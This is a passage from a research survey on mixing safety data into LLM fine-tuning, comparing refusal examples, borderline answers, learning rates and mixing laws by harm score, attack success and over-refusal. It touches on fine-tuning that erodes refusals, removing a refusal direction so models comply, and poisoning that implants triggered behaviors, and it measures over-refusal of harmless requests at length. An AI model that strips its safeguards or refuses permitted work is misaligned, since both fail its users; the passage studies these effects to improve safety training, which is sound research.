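Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, also asked which safety examples are most useful. They added 50 to 1,000 safety examples written by Bianchi and colleagues to 20,000 general ones, then fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on the mixture with LoRA for three passes.

Researchers used a classifier to sort safety data into four types: refusals of harmful requests, safe answers to harmful requests, refusals of safe requests, and answers to safe requests. They then added 50 examples of one type at a time. Refusals of harmful requests reduced harmful responses the most, and helpfulness stayed about the same for all four types.

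Their most consistent sampling method keeps only these refusals and draws equally from each category of harm, such as violence or fraud. This method produced the balanced BeaverTails refusals in the GSM8K table. Other versions pick the examples closest to the center of each category, or those most similar to labeled examples from BeaverTails.

The table compares the balanced refusals with random sampling, which the researchers repeated ten times. The harm score is the 0-to-4 rating that Bianchi and colleagues used. The attack success rate comes from SALAD-Bench, a separate set of prompts modified to get past a model's refusals.

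| Safety examples | Safety share | Harm score, random | Harm score, balanced refusals | Attack success, random | Attack success, balanced refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
| 50 | 0.25% | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
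| 500 | 2.4% | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Careful selection matters most when there are few examples. Training on 150 balanced refusals gives about the same harm score as training on 205 randomly sampled ones, estimated by linear interpolation between the random-sampling results at 150 and 250. From 500 examples onwards, the two methods are too close to tell apart. Over-refusal on XSTest rose noticeably with more examples, while the reductions in harm got smaller.

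The abstract claims that harmfulness fell by up to 41% with only 0.05% more training data, and the conference version, *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget* (2025), repeats both figures. The 0.05% appears to be ten times too small. The 41% matches a fall in harmfulness from 2.37 to 1.39 when 100 examples were added to 20,000, an increase of 0.5%. Adding 0.05% would mean ten examples, but the smallest addition in the results is 50.

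The 41% is also a favorable case. It comes from a single run of the version based on similarity to BeaverTails, which did slightly worse with 150 examples (1.44) than with 100. Random sampling with 100 examples reduced the harm score by 22%, and balanced refusals by 33% on average.

Pham and colleagues present the experiment as a way to stop a model from forgetting its safety training, but they call the model LLaMA 2 7B, without "Chat", which normally means the base model. The base model had little refusal training to forget, so if they used it, the main results belong with attempts to raise refusal rather than preserve it.

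In a smaller comparison, the base Llama 3 had a harm score of 2.09 with 50 randomly sampled safety examples, while its aligned version scored 1.28. With 100 examples, the base model still scored 1.80. An aligned model may therefore need a smaller share of safety data than a base model does. Balanced refusals had lower average harm scores than random sampling on both versions, and on Qwen and Mistral models.

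### Repairing a fine-tuned model with one example

After fine-tuning was over, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, trained the model on a single safety example for ten passes with a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, that example is about 0.01% of the total fine-tuning data, but it is all of the data in the final stage. This is an extreme case of the concentration that affected over-refusal in the Portuguese experiment.

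They chose the example from 256 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal written by Llama 2 7B Chat. The choice is a bilevel problem with this outer objective:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{harmful}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_w\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{task}}\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_* \,\|\, \pi_w\big) + \lambda \|w\|_2^2$$

In this formula, $w$ indicates which examples the method selects, and $\pi_w$ is the model after training on them. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two models' output probabilities are. The repaired model should respond to harmful prompts like the original model $\pi_0$ and to task prompts like the fine-tuned model $\pi_*$. The last term discourages selecting many examples. The winning example pairs a question about how to bypass system security checks with a short refusal.

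The table below gives attack success rates. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is the rate after fine-tuning and the second is after the repair. The last column gives results for task data with 100 harmful examples added.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | GSM8K | SAMSum dialogue summaries | GSM8K plus 100 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 7.6% / 0.0% | 30.9% / 0.0% | 93.6% / 0.0% |
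| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 29.4% / 16.4% | 45.2% / 18.5% | 97.0% / 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1% | 14.5% / 9.1% | 33.9% / 10.3% | 96.4% / 10.0% |

Task scores fell by at most 0.3 points in these runs. The repair also worked on Llama 2 7B Chat and on GPT-4.1, although the GPT-4.1 repair used at least ten examples because OpenAI's interface requires that many. Such small repairs may work because fine-tuning shifts safety behavior without erasing it, as *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* argues.

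The choice of example still mattered. On a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples, three refusals of general requests lowered the attack success rate from 95.2% to between 0% and 0.3%. A refusal about malware lowered it only to 16.4%, and one about personal financial advice to 15.2%. Adding more safety examples barely improved safety but noticeably lowered the task score.

In every case in the table, the repaired model complied with fewer harmful requests than the original model did, so the repair might also have made the models refuse more harmless requests. Zhang, He and colleagues checked for side effects with scores on the fine-tuning task, MMLU (a multiple-choice knowledge test) and MT-Bench (80 open-ended questions). None of these tests focuses on harmless requests that look dangerous, so stable scores do not rule out over-refusal, as in the LLaMA experiment.

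The outer objective also omits borderline prompts, covering only harmful prompts and task prompts. This omission is more worrying because the repair may partly teach a model to give short, unhelpful replies to anything that sounds suspicious. The researchers tried an alternative repair example that paired the prompt "Tell me something bad" with a reply that the model does not understand the question. Attack success fell to zero on both Llama models, even though that reply is hardly a refusal.

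Over-refusal comes up only in a separate experiment, where the researchers changed the model's weights directly in the direction given by a safety example's gradient. Attack success dropped sharply once the strength of the change passed 0.8. Above 1.2, the task score fell quickly, which they attribute to the model refusing harmless requests. That score is based on database queries, so a milder rise in over-refusal on borderline requests might not have shown up at lower strengths.

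### Preserving refusals without safety data

Some of the loss of refusals may come from the training settings rather than the training data. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 7B Chat and the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on Dolly, a collection of about 14,400 ordinary instructions, with no safety data. Changing the training settings cut the attack success rate from 15.96% to 4.62%, while MT-Bench scores stayed similar.

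Three changes made the difference: a lower learning rate, a larger batch size (the number of examples the model processes before each update) and accumulating gradients over several batches before changing the weights. All three make the training path smoother. Extra passes over the data compensated for the slower learning caused by the lower learning rate. The proposed explanation is that large, noisy steps push a model out of a region of weights in which it stays safe.

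These rates come from keyword matching, which counts a response as safe if it contains a listed refusal phrase. The share of responses without such a phrase fell from 16% to about 5%, but some of those responses may have been harmless.

Kim and colleagues also tried keeping a running average of the weights during training:

$$\theta_{\text{EMA},t} = \eta\,\theta_{\text{EMA},t-1} + (1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

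A value of $\eta$ close to 1 keeps the averaged model near its starting point for longer. This lowered the attack success rate to about 3%, again without safety data.

The task data also made a large difference. Training on Alpaca gave an attack success rate of 18.46%, while training on ORCA gave 0.0% with 15,000 examples and 0.19% with 50,000, leaving almost nothing for safety data to fix in that setup. ORCA was the most similar of the three to a public safety dataset, but the similarity was so low (0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1) that Kim and colleagues doubt it fully explains the result.

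Other researchers see a deeper conflict between safety and new skills. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, describe the loss of safety as inevitable and derive theoretical limits on the trade-off. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures gradients and finds that updates for the new task often oppose those that preserve safety. The Dolly result shows that poor settings can account for much of the loss, but it does not refute this conflict, because 4.62% of attacks still succeeded.

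### What a ratio sweep at one setting can measure

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found a similar effect in the DataRx experiments. Before adding safety data, they compared learning rates of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2 \times 10^{-4}$, and the higher rate led to a much larger loss of safety on all three models and most tasks. They used the higher rate for the main experiments, so their ratio sweep measures how well safety data makes up for a high learning rate. It can't show how much safety data a run at a lower rate would need.

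Suppose, with invented numbers, that attack success is 16% without safety data and 5% with a 1% safety share. If a lower learning rate also gives 5% without any safety data, a developer who varies only the share will conclude that the model needs 1%, when it may need none at the lower rate. A lower learning rate may not always reduce the best share, though, because the model also learns less from each safety example and may need more of them to correct any remaining loss of refusal.

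Lowering the learning rate also has limits. Mistral, which complied with 65.5% of the prompts on one harmful-request test before fine-tuning, still became substantially less safe at the lower rate. The lower rate also gave worse accuracy on most tasks. More passes over the data might close some of that gap, as in the Dolly experiment, but the comparison did not test this.

A fairer sweep would vary both the safety share and the learning rate. On GSM8K, a developer could try safety shares of 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 5% at each of the two learning rates, with three random seeds, for 24 runs in total. Comparing models at the same task accuracy, rather than after the same number of steps, would avoid favoring runs that learned less mathematics. Each model would also need a test on borderline requests, because lowering the learning rate could produce the same attack success rate as raising the safety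 share but a very different level of over-refusal.

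## What the safety data contains and how that changes the best share

Two safety sets of the same size can have opposite effects, as Aegis and BeaverTails did on Llama, and noisy data is not the only reason. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* took a Llama 3.1 8B model that had learned to follow general instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on three different sets of 2,400 safety examples.

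| Safety examples | Unsafe responses to harmful requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests only | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |
| Helpful answers to borderline requests only | 27.4% | 18.1% |

Both columns are averages over several benchmarks. Every run used the same number of safety examples and no general data, yet over-refusal ranged from 18.1% to 56.5%. A single weight for "safety" sets how much safety data the model trains on, but the model's behavior also depends on the mix of examples in that data.

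### Refusal statements and rationales

Even refusals of harmful requests vary. Most give a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explain what is wrong with the request. Of the 2,163 responses that Bianchi and colleagues used, 1,922 follow this pattern.

*Refuse without Refusal* rewrote these responses in three versions: statements only, rationales only, and both. It trained four base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on each version, together with 1,024 general examples. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of safe XSTest prompts that the model answered, and the second is its harmful compliance on the MaliciousInstruct test. Harmful compliance on the AdvBench test never exceeded 3%.

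| Safety count (share) | Statements only | Rationales only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 (20%) | 48% / 2% | 71% / 6% | 39% / 2% |
| 512 (33%) | 32% / 0% | 75% / 4% | 37% / 1% |
| 1,024 (50%) | 24% / 0% | 71% / 1% | 36% / 2% |
| 2,048 (67%) | 16% / 0% | 70% / 0% | 35% / 1% |

The shares are calculated on the assumption that the general data stayed at 1,024 examples. With statements alone, the smallest set is best because harmful compliance is already very low and more data mainly increases over-refusal. With rationales alone, the largest set looks best because harmful compliance falls to zero and over-refusal hardly changes. A developer who tuned the safety share on one type of data and then switched to the other could end up far from the best share.

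Even with rationales, over-refusal rose on some models as safety examples were added. Between 256 and 2,048 examples, the percentage of safe XSTest prompts answered fell from 68% to 60% for Gemma and from 65% to 54% for Qwen. With statements alone, it started lower and fell by similar amounts, from 50% to 40% for Gemma and from 31% to 20% for Qwen. Rationales also made some models less safe at some dataset sizes. With 512 examples, compliance on MaliciousInstruct was 12% for Mistral and 11% for Gemma with rationales, compared with 2% and 0% with statements alone.

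Length does not explain the advantage of rationales. Statements averaged 89 characters and rationales 361, so rationales made up a larger share of the training text yet caused less over-refusal. When each rationale was cut to its first sentence, about 98 characters on average, Llama still answered 74% of the safe prompts.

The opening of the response matters more. With 256 examples containing both parts, Llama answered 39% of the safe prompts when the statement came first and 60% when it came last. Using 15 different wordings for the opening statement raised the rate from 39% to 55%. Even a harmless opening can lower the rate, which fell from 71% to 44% when every rationale began with "Thank you for asking!" The model may learn to follow a phrase that appears only in the safety data with a cautious response.

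Rationales also worked better when they named the requested action. Llama answered 80% of the safe prompts after training on specific rationales and 66% after training on generic ones.

Dropping the statement did not make Llama easier to manipulate. On four sets of prompts that included disguised harmful requests, harmful compliance averaged 20% with rationales alone, 21% with both parts and 25% with statements alone. However, a developer who trains on rationales alone needs a judge that assesses the meaning of a response, because a program that searches for "I'm sorry" could count a rationale as compliance.

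### Harmless cues that become refusal triggers

Harmful training requests also contain harmless words, and a model can learn to refuse harmless requests that use them. *Refuse without Refusal* tested this by adding refusal statements only to the roughly 51 training responses whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", Llama answered 72% of harmless prompts containing it, down from 88% with rationales alone. The effect sometimes extended beyond the chosen word. The share of harmless prompts about money that Llama answered fell from 60% to 42% or lower in all five versions, including the four that targeted other words.

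*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues refusal triggers and defines them as the wording left in a harmful training request after the explicitly harmful parts are removed. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video contains "Can you help me" and "create a video", which are also common in ordinary requests.

To extract the triggers, they had GPT-4o turn each harmful request into a harmless one while keeping as much of the original as possible. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about accessing the cabinet legally and securely. They checked that GPT-4o would answer each new request, then rewrote it at three levels of increasing distance from the original.

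Before training, an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 refused less than 4% of these harmless requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of the closest requests and 96% of the most distant ones. When benign data had 80% of the weight in the loss, it still refused 71% of the closest requests and 45% of the most distant ones. In a related test, Llama 2's internal representations of the benign prompts it refused were closer to those of the triggers than were its representations of the benign prompts it answered. This is only a correlation, but it fits the rewriting experiment.

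The proposed remedy is to train on helpful answers to the triggers themselves. Xue and colleagues compared 248 matched examples with about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca. With the matched examples, the Llama model refused 21% of the prompts in Koala, a set of ordinary user questions, and 59% of the borderline prompts in OR-Bench. With Alpaca, it refused 57% of the Koala prompts and almost 100% of the OR-Bench prompts. The model trained on matched examples was modestly less safe, with an attack success rate on SorryBench of 8.0%, compared with 1.4% for Alpaca.

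These refusal rates, measured by keyword matching, are still higher than before training, when the model refused 5% of the Koala prompts and 17% of the OR-Bench prompts. None of the paper's ten supervised fine-tuning comparisons (five tests on each of two models) supports its claim that the method lowers refusals below the starting level.

The Alpaca baseline is also surprisingly bad, with the model refusing 96% of GSM8K's math problems. By contrast, Bianchi and colleagues mixed 2,000 safety examples with 20,000 general ones without hurting ordinary benchmarks. The training loss weights harmful and benign data separately, so the number of Alpaca examples doesn't show how much they influenced the model. The comparison supports matching benign data to the refusals, but it probably exaggerates the benefit.

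### Crossing refusals with answers to borderline requests

*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* searched for the best balance between these two kinds of data. To make the borderline requests difficult, one language model rewrote each request until a safety classifier flagged it, while another checked that it was still harmless. A human annotator judged 91% of a sample of 200 suitable.

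The researchers first trained on 600 to 1,800 refusals without any borderline data. Unsafe responses fell from 2.75% with 600 refusals to 1.00% with 1,000 and 0.70% with 1,800, while over-refusal stayed between 11.4% and 13.0%. They then added borderline data to the three middle sizes. Each cell below gives the rate of unsafe responses, then over-refusal, in percent.

| Refusals | No borderline data | 600 borderline | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
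|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 / 13.0 | 1.90 / 3.2 | 1.95 / 2.0 | 1.55 / 2.2 | 1.60 / 1.2 | 1.50 / 1.0 |
| 1,200 | 0.85 / 12.0 | 1.45 / 4.0 | 1.45 / 2.8 | 1.10 / 2.8 | 1.10 / 1.4 | 1.20 / 1.8 |
| 1,400 | 0.80 / 12.2 | 1.15 / 5.0 | 1.10 / 2.4 | 1.10 / 4.2 | 1.10 / 2.0 | 1.05 / 1.6 |

Adding 1,200 borderline examples to 1,200 refusals doubled the amount of safety data but cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%. More safety data can therefore lower over-refusal, although over-refusal rose when Bianchi and colleagues added mostly refusals.

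Results change little near the chosen mixture of 1,200 refusals and 1,200 borderline examples. On validation sets of 2,000 harmful and 500 borderline prompts, that mixture gave 22 unsafe responses and 7 unnecessary refusals. The four nearest mixtures gave 22 to 32 unsafe responses and 6 to 14 unnecessary refusals. Differences this small could be noise, since each mixture has only one reported result. For the chosen mixture and two others (1,000 refusals with 1,400 borderline examples, and 1,400 of each), no mixture in the grid improves one measure without worsening the other. Results change more when the borderline data is reduced. With 1,200 refusals and 600 borderline examples, the model refused 20 of the 500 borderline prompts.

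Some of this flatness may come from an easy test, because the validation prompts came from the same sources as the training data and the borderline ones went through the same rewriting process. On other benchmarks, the model trained on the chosen mixture had over-refusal rates from 10.5% to 51.9%, which leaves much more room for mixtures to differ. The researchers also ran the grid at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ but trained the final model at $10^{-5}$, where a different balance might be better. Since none of the grid runs included general data, they can't be used to determine how large the safety share should be in a full SFT mixture.

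### Paired benign requests

A borderline request can also share its topic with a harmful one. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to refuse political manipulation but still answer factual questions about politics. In one run where the training data contained only refusals, refusal of manipulative prompts rose from 9.5% to 84.8%, but over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 2% to 74%.

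To teach a model to tell harmful prompts from benign ones on the same subject, researchers turned harmful training prompts into pairs containing one of each. The benign prompt might ask what role the Australian Border Force played in a refugee policy, while the harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious. Adding 4,986 of the benign prompts to training lowered over-refusal on held-out benign prompts from 32.9% to 4.2%, but refusal of the harmful prompts paired with them also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

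The improvement was limited to requests similar to the training pairs. In another comparison, 5,000 paired benign requests lowered over-refusal on the held-out pairs from 53.0% to 4.6% but left it at 13.2% on XSTest. For a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, over-refusal fell from 82.0% to 28.7% on the pairs but rose from 18.0% to 19.2% on XSTest. A search that measured over-refusal only on XSTest would have shown no benefit from including the pairs.

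Other benign data did change the XSTest results. When López-Ávila and colleagues kept almost the same benign prompts but replaced borrowed responses with the model's own verified ones, over-refusal fell from 15.2% to 5.2%, while harmful compliance rose modestly. Adding 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words also reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The effect of these prompts on harmful compliance is unclear because the paper reports a decrease in the text but an increase in a figure caption.

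The benefit of the pairs is much larger than the variation between random seeds, which changed over-refusal on the held-out pairs by at most 6.5 points in three repeated recipes. But the same generator wrote the training and test pairs, so the result may overstate how well the model handles pairs written by people. The training method also uses the usual SFT loss only for refusals. For benign data, it penalizes departures from the original model's output probabilities, so the same number of pairs might have a different effect in a standard SFT mixture.

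### Which domains to separate, and what each one costs

In a mixture search, each domain within the safety data should contain examples that have a similar effect on the operating point. A developer can test whether two groups belong in the same domain by adding the same number of examples from each to separate copies of a mixture and comparing the changes in over-refusal and harmful-prompt refusal. If the changes differ by more than the variation between repeated runs, the groups need separate weights.

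Refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to borderline requests clearly meet this standard. Paired requests and harmless prompts with dangerous wording could also be separated from each other, since they improved different tests of over-refusal. Different types of harm may also need separate weights, because Tan and colleagues found that responses to malicious intent stopped improving at a smaller amount of data than responses to explicitly harmful content.

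It is better to choose the form of the refusals before searching for the best data mixture. Developers can rewrite the responses, so they have little reason to use trial runs to find the best proportion of stock refusals. Giving stock refusals a separate weight makes sense only if the responses cannot change, as when a developer has to use an existing dataset.

How much extra work another domain adds depends on the search method. The table starts with six domains, one of them safety, and then splits safety into two or three domains.

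| Method | Six domains | Safety split in two | Safety split in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' law, $4K+1$ runs | 25 | 29 | 33 |
| Olmix's recommended minimum, $3(K+1)$ runs | 21 | 24 | 27 |
| Mao and Du's law with pair terms, at least $K(K+1)/2$ runs | 21 | 28 | 36 |
| Full grid in steps of 10% | 3,003 | 8,008 | 19,448 |

A fitted law without pair terms needs three or four more runs per domain. The law with pair terms needs seven more runs for the first split and eight more for the next, but it can represent an interaction between refusals and borderline answers. These counts assume one run per mixture, so using three seeds would triple them. A method like DoReMi can add a domain without another run.

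If even a few more runs are too expensive, a developer could fix the ratio of refusals to borderline answers and search only for their combined share. The flat region in the grid makes one-to-one a reasonable starting ratio for similar data. A few runs at other ratios, tested on both XSTest and matched pairs, would show whether it suits the model.

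## Whether mixture search carries over to refusal as a target

The run counts for splitting safety data are based on the assumption that a law fitted to mixture weights can predict refusal. The evidence for this assumption is indirect, because a literature search found no mixing law fitted to refusal rates and no proxy-model search that chooses fixed weights by refusal rate.

The closest papers each address only part of the problem. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* chooses its mixture by unsafe responses and over-refusal, but it trains the 8-billion-parameter model on every mixture in the grid and fits no formula. *AutoMixAlign* adjusts weights automatically and includes a harmlessness task, but its target is a preference loss. *Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (Shihab, Afrin and Sharma, 2026) trains a small proxy to learn a policy that changes the mixture during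 training. The policy's reward can include a safety term, but most of it comes from changes in loss.

### Why a few examples can change refusal sharply

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites Bianchi and colleagues for the rule of thumb that a mixture with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to about 95% of toxic prompts. Two accounts from 2024 suggest why so little refusal data can have this effect.

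Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in open chat models depends largely on a single direction in each model's activations. Removing the direction made the models comply with harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If a model can already recognize harmful requests, fine-tuning only has to connect that recognition to refusing, which may take only a few examples.

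Qi and colleagues (2024) argued that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A response that opens with "I cannot" usually continues as a refusal, so training only has to change how the response begins.

If a model always picks the most probable next token and can only open with a refusal or with compliance, raising the probability of the refusing opening from 45% to 55% crosses a threshold and switches the response completely. Across many prompts, the refusal rate climbs quickly while many are close to that threshold, then flattens when few are left to switch. Benign prompts that resemble harmful ones start further from the threshold and switch later, which would explain why over-refusal keeps rising after refusal of harmful prompts has leveled off.

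This can be tested by assuming that each prompt has a score and that the model refuses when the score is above zero. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, each refusal rate corresponds to an average score. Making the model more cautious about everything would raise the average scores of harmful and benign prompts by the same amount. The table applies this conversion to the Arabic experiments of Zbib and colleagues and to the grid of refusals and borderline answers, counting safe responses in the grid as refusals.

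| Change in training data | Change in average score, harmful prompts | Change in average score, benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B: refusals raised from 5% to 30% | +0.35 | +0.38 |
| ALLaM 7B: refusals raised from 5% to 30% | +0.18 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B: 1,200 borderline answers added to 1,200 refusals | −0.10 | −1.02 |

A larger share of refusals made Qwen more cautious with benign and harmful prompts by about the same amount, as moving a threshold would. ALLaM became more cautious mainly with benign prompts, so it got slightly worse at telling them apart from harmful ones. Borderline answers lowered the scores of benign prompts ten times as much as those of harmful prompts. A single refusal direction with a movable threshold can therefore explain the effect of extra refusals, but borderline data must also change how the model scores prompts. The exact numbers depend on the assumption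 that scores are normally distributed.

A failed DPO run in the Portuguese project supports the idea that the first token determines whether a model refuses. By the end of training, the model separated preferred refusals from harmful answers almost perfectly, but it refused none of 16 held-out harmful prompts when it wrote its own responses. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* explains that the training metric compares two complete responses, while behavior depends on which token the model picks first.

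The reported figures make this explanation plausible. DPO's reward for a response is a constant, here 0.1, times the logarithm of how much more probable the response has become. The average reward for refusals reached 0.85, which means they had become about 4,900 times as probable. In a refusal of 50 tokens, a rise of only 19% in each token's probability would produce that figure. Such a small rise would rarely turn an unlikely opening into the most likely one.

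But Llama also learned to respond safely from the rationales in *Refuse without Refusal*, which did not open with a fixed phrase, so stock openings are only part of the explanation.

### Thresholds in learning facts

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured a sharp threshold in mixture weights, though for memorizing facts rather than for refusals. They generated biographies of invented people, each with five facts such as a birth city and an employer, and mixed them with web text. They counted a fact as memorized if the model completed a sentence about it with exactly the right value.

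A 70-million-parameter model trained on 320,000 biographies had near-zero accuracy until the biographies made up more than about 30% of the mixture. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies had near-zero accuracy at 30% but reached 80% at a 40% share. Similar jumps occurred in models of 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Training for longer hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, the 70-million-parameter model was trained on each biography about 3,000 times and memorized almost none.

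Their explanation treats the model as having a limited capacity to divide between facts and web text. Let $r$ be the share of the biographies, $p$ the frequency of each fact within them, and $F(M)$ the lowest possible loss on web text for a model of capacity $M$. One more unit of capacity lowers the total loss by $rp$ if the model spends it on facts, or by $-(1-r)F'(M)$ if the model spends it on web text. A model that minimizes total loss learns the facts only if

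$$\frac{r}{1-r}\,p > -F'(M)$$

If web loss falls as a power of capacity, $F(M) = C + A M^{-\alpha}$, then for small shares the threshold is approximately

$$r_{\text{threshold}} \approx \frac{\alpha A}{p\,M^{\alpha+1}}$$

Larger models therefore need a smaller share. Gu and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ at 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283 on model size. Their experiments gave 1.152, close to the prediction. With the measured exponent, doubling the model's size lowers the frequency a fact needs by a factor of about 2.2.

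The formula also predicts that discarding some facts can help, because each remaining fact then appears more often. Keeping 25%, 50% and 56.25% of the 1.28 million biographies raised a 410-million-parameter model's accuracy from near zero to 23.5%, 37.5% and 39.8%, respectively. When 62.5% were kept, each biography again appeared too rarely, and accuracy fell to near zero.

Refusals share a response, so learning one can help a model refuse many other requests, whereas learning one person's birthplace doesn't help it learn another's. If all refusals together act like a single fact, $p$ is close to 1 instead of about 1 in 320,000, and the threshold for $r$ would be far lower. That would fit the small shares of safety data that work in practice, but nobody has derived a threshold for refusal this way. The theory also describes a model that has trained long enough to use its capacity as well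 as possible, and a fine-tuning run of a few hundred steps may be far from that point.

Harmful requests that a model can recognize only with specialist knowledge, such as the question about acetomorphine, could still have thresholds like those for facts. Gu and colleagues expect less obvious jumps with mixed, real-world data, even though individual facts may still need a minimum frequency to be learned. Similarly, the average refusal rate across many kinds of harm could rise smoothly while the rate for some kinds does not improve.

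### Whether count or share matters

The biographies show that a large number of examples cannot always make up for a small share of the mixture. Work on poisoning suggests the opposite for some behaviors. Souly and colleagues reported in 2025 that a near-constant number of samples can implant a behavior regardless of the size of the training set. The difference may be partly that a planted behavior depends on a rare trigger, so ordinary data contains almost nothing that works against it. Harmful requests, however, share many words with ordinary ones, and ordinary data can teach a model to answer requests that contain those words.

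In the Portuguese scan, over-refusal changed greatly while the number of refusals stayed constant. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) found the same pattern in models of 3 and 8 billion parameters. It first trained them on harmful adversarial prompts alone, then on the same prompts in the same order, interleaved with an equal number of benign prompts that had the same adversarial framing.

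The 8-billion-parameter model's over-refusal rate fell from 74–84% to 30–51% on two sets of benign prompts that looked like jailbreaks, and from 32–36% to 14–17% on plain benign prompts. The attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the researchers chose the harmful prompts by difficulty, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they chose them at random. With the same number of harmful examples, over-refusal changed much more than safety did.

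Both experiments also changed the total amount of training, so they cannot show that share alone is responsible. They do suggest the hypothesis that the number of refusals mainly determines whether a model learns to refuse, while their balance with benign data mainly determines how far refusal spreads. If so, in the four-run grid suggested earlier (500 or 2,000 safety examples, with 10,000 or 40,000 general ones), refusal of harmful prompts would depend mainly on the number of safety examples, and over-refusal would depend mainly on their share of the mixture.

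If the hypothesis is right, short trial runs would mislead a mixture search. Suppose harmful-prompt refusal depends only on the number of safety examples $n$, according to this invented formula:

$$h(n) = \frac{1}{1 + (100/n)^2}$$

With a 1% safety share, a trial run of 2,000 examples has 20 safety examples and a refusal rate of 3.8%, while a full run of 20,000 examples has 200 and a refusal rate of 80%. A developer who looked only at the trial run would think that 1% was far too little. The trial run's over-refusal rate might still be close to the full run's, because over-refusal would depend on the share. A law for refusal may therefore need both the share and the total amount of data as inputs, and perhaps a different form for refusal and over-refusal.

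### Which curves the formulas can fit

The exponential law cannot fit a rate that falls and then rises as the safety share grows. To see why, take any two mixtures $u$ and $v$ and move in a straight line from one to the other, so that $w(s) = u + s(v - u)$ for $s$ between 0 and 1. The law's prediction is

$$\hat L(s) = c + k\exp\Big(\sum_j a_j u_j\Big)\exp\Big(s\sum_j a_j (v_j - u_j)\Big)$$

Only the last factor changes with $s$. Because the sum inside it is constant, the factor always rises, always falls or stays the same as $s$ increases. Raising the safety share while keeping the other domains in proportion to one another follows such a line, so the prediction cannot switch between rising and falling.

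This matters because adding safety data sometimes raises the attack success rate after first lowering it, as Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found with DataRx. *GR-SAP* (2026), which mixes safety data into task fine-tuning to preserve refusals, reports U-shaped curves in most of its tests, with the best mixing ratio at about 0.1. When the ratio increased from there to 0.3, Llama 3's harmful score on WildJailbreak rose from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on GSM8K, and from 0.62% to 4.54% after training on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. The paper suggests that too much added data disturbs the model's existing safety training.

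A fitted exponential can only rise or only fall, so it would miss that turn and might recommend either no safety data or the highest share allowed. In the Portuguese scan, though, this limitation could help, because the final rise in over-refusal may be noise.

The limitation applies to a single exponential term. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* presents the general form of Data Mixing Laws as a sum of such terms, one for each hidden component of the validation data. A sum can fall and then rise, as $e^{s} + e^{-2s}$ does, but it needs more parameters. If every coefficient is positive, the sum can have only one minimum and no peak between two lower points.

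The quadratic law from Mao and Du can also change direction, because its pair terms give it the form $A + Bs + Cs^2$ along a straight line of mixtures, and this can have one minimum or one maximum. It fits a sudden rise followed by a long plateau poorly, because a quadratic that is nearly flat from 2% to 50% cannot also rise by 94 points between 0% and 2%. It can also predict rates below 0% or above 100%. Fitting the quadratic to the log odds of refusal, $\log(h/(1-h))$, would prevent this.

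Tree regressors such as LightGBM can fit almost any shape because they divide the mixtures into groups and predict a constant for each. But each group needs enough runs, and LightGBM's default minimum is 20, so with 64 runs it could not isolate a steep region that contained only five. A developer would have to lower that minimum and accept noisier predictions.

Xu and colleagues also list the Gaussian process, which a method called DUET uses. A Gaussian process predicts a smooth curve and estimates how uncertain the prediction is at each mixture, which helps in choosing the mixture for the next run. Standard versions assume the curve is about equally smooth everywhere, so they too would work better with the safety share on a logarithmic scale.

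For the invented refusal curve, a much simpler formula is exact:

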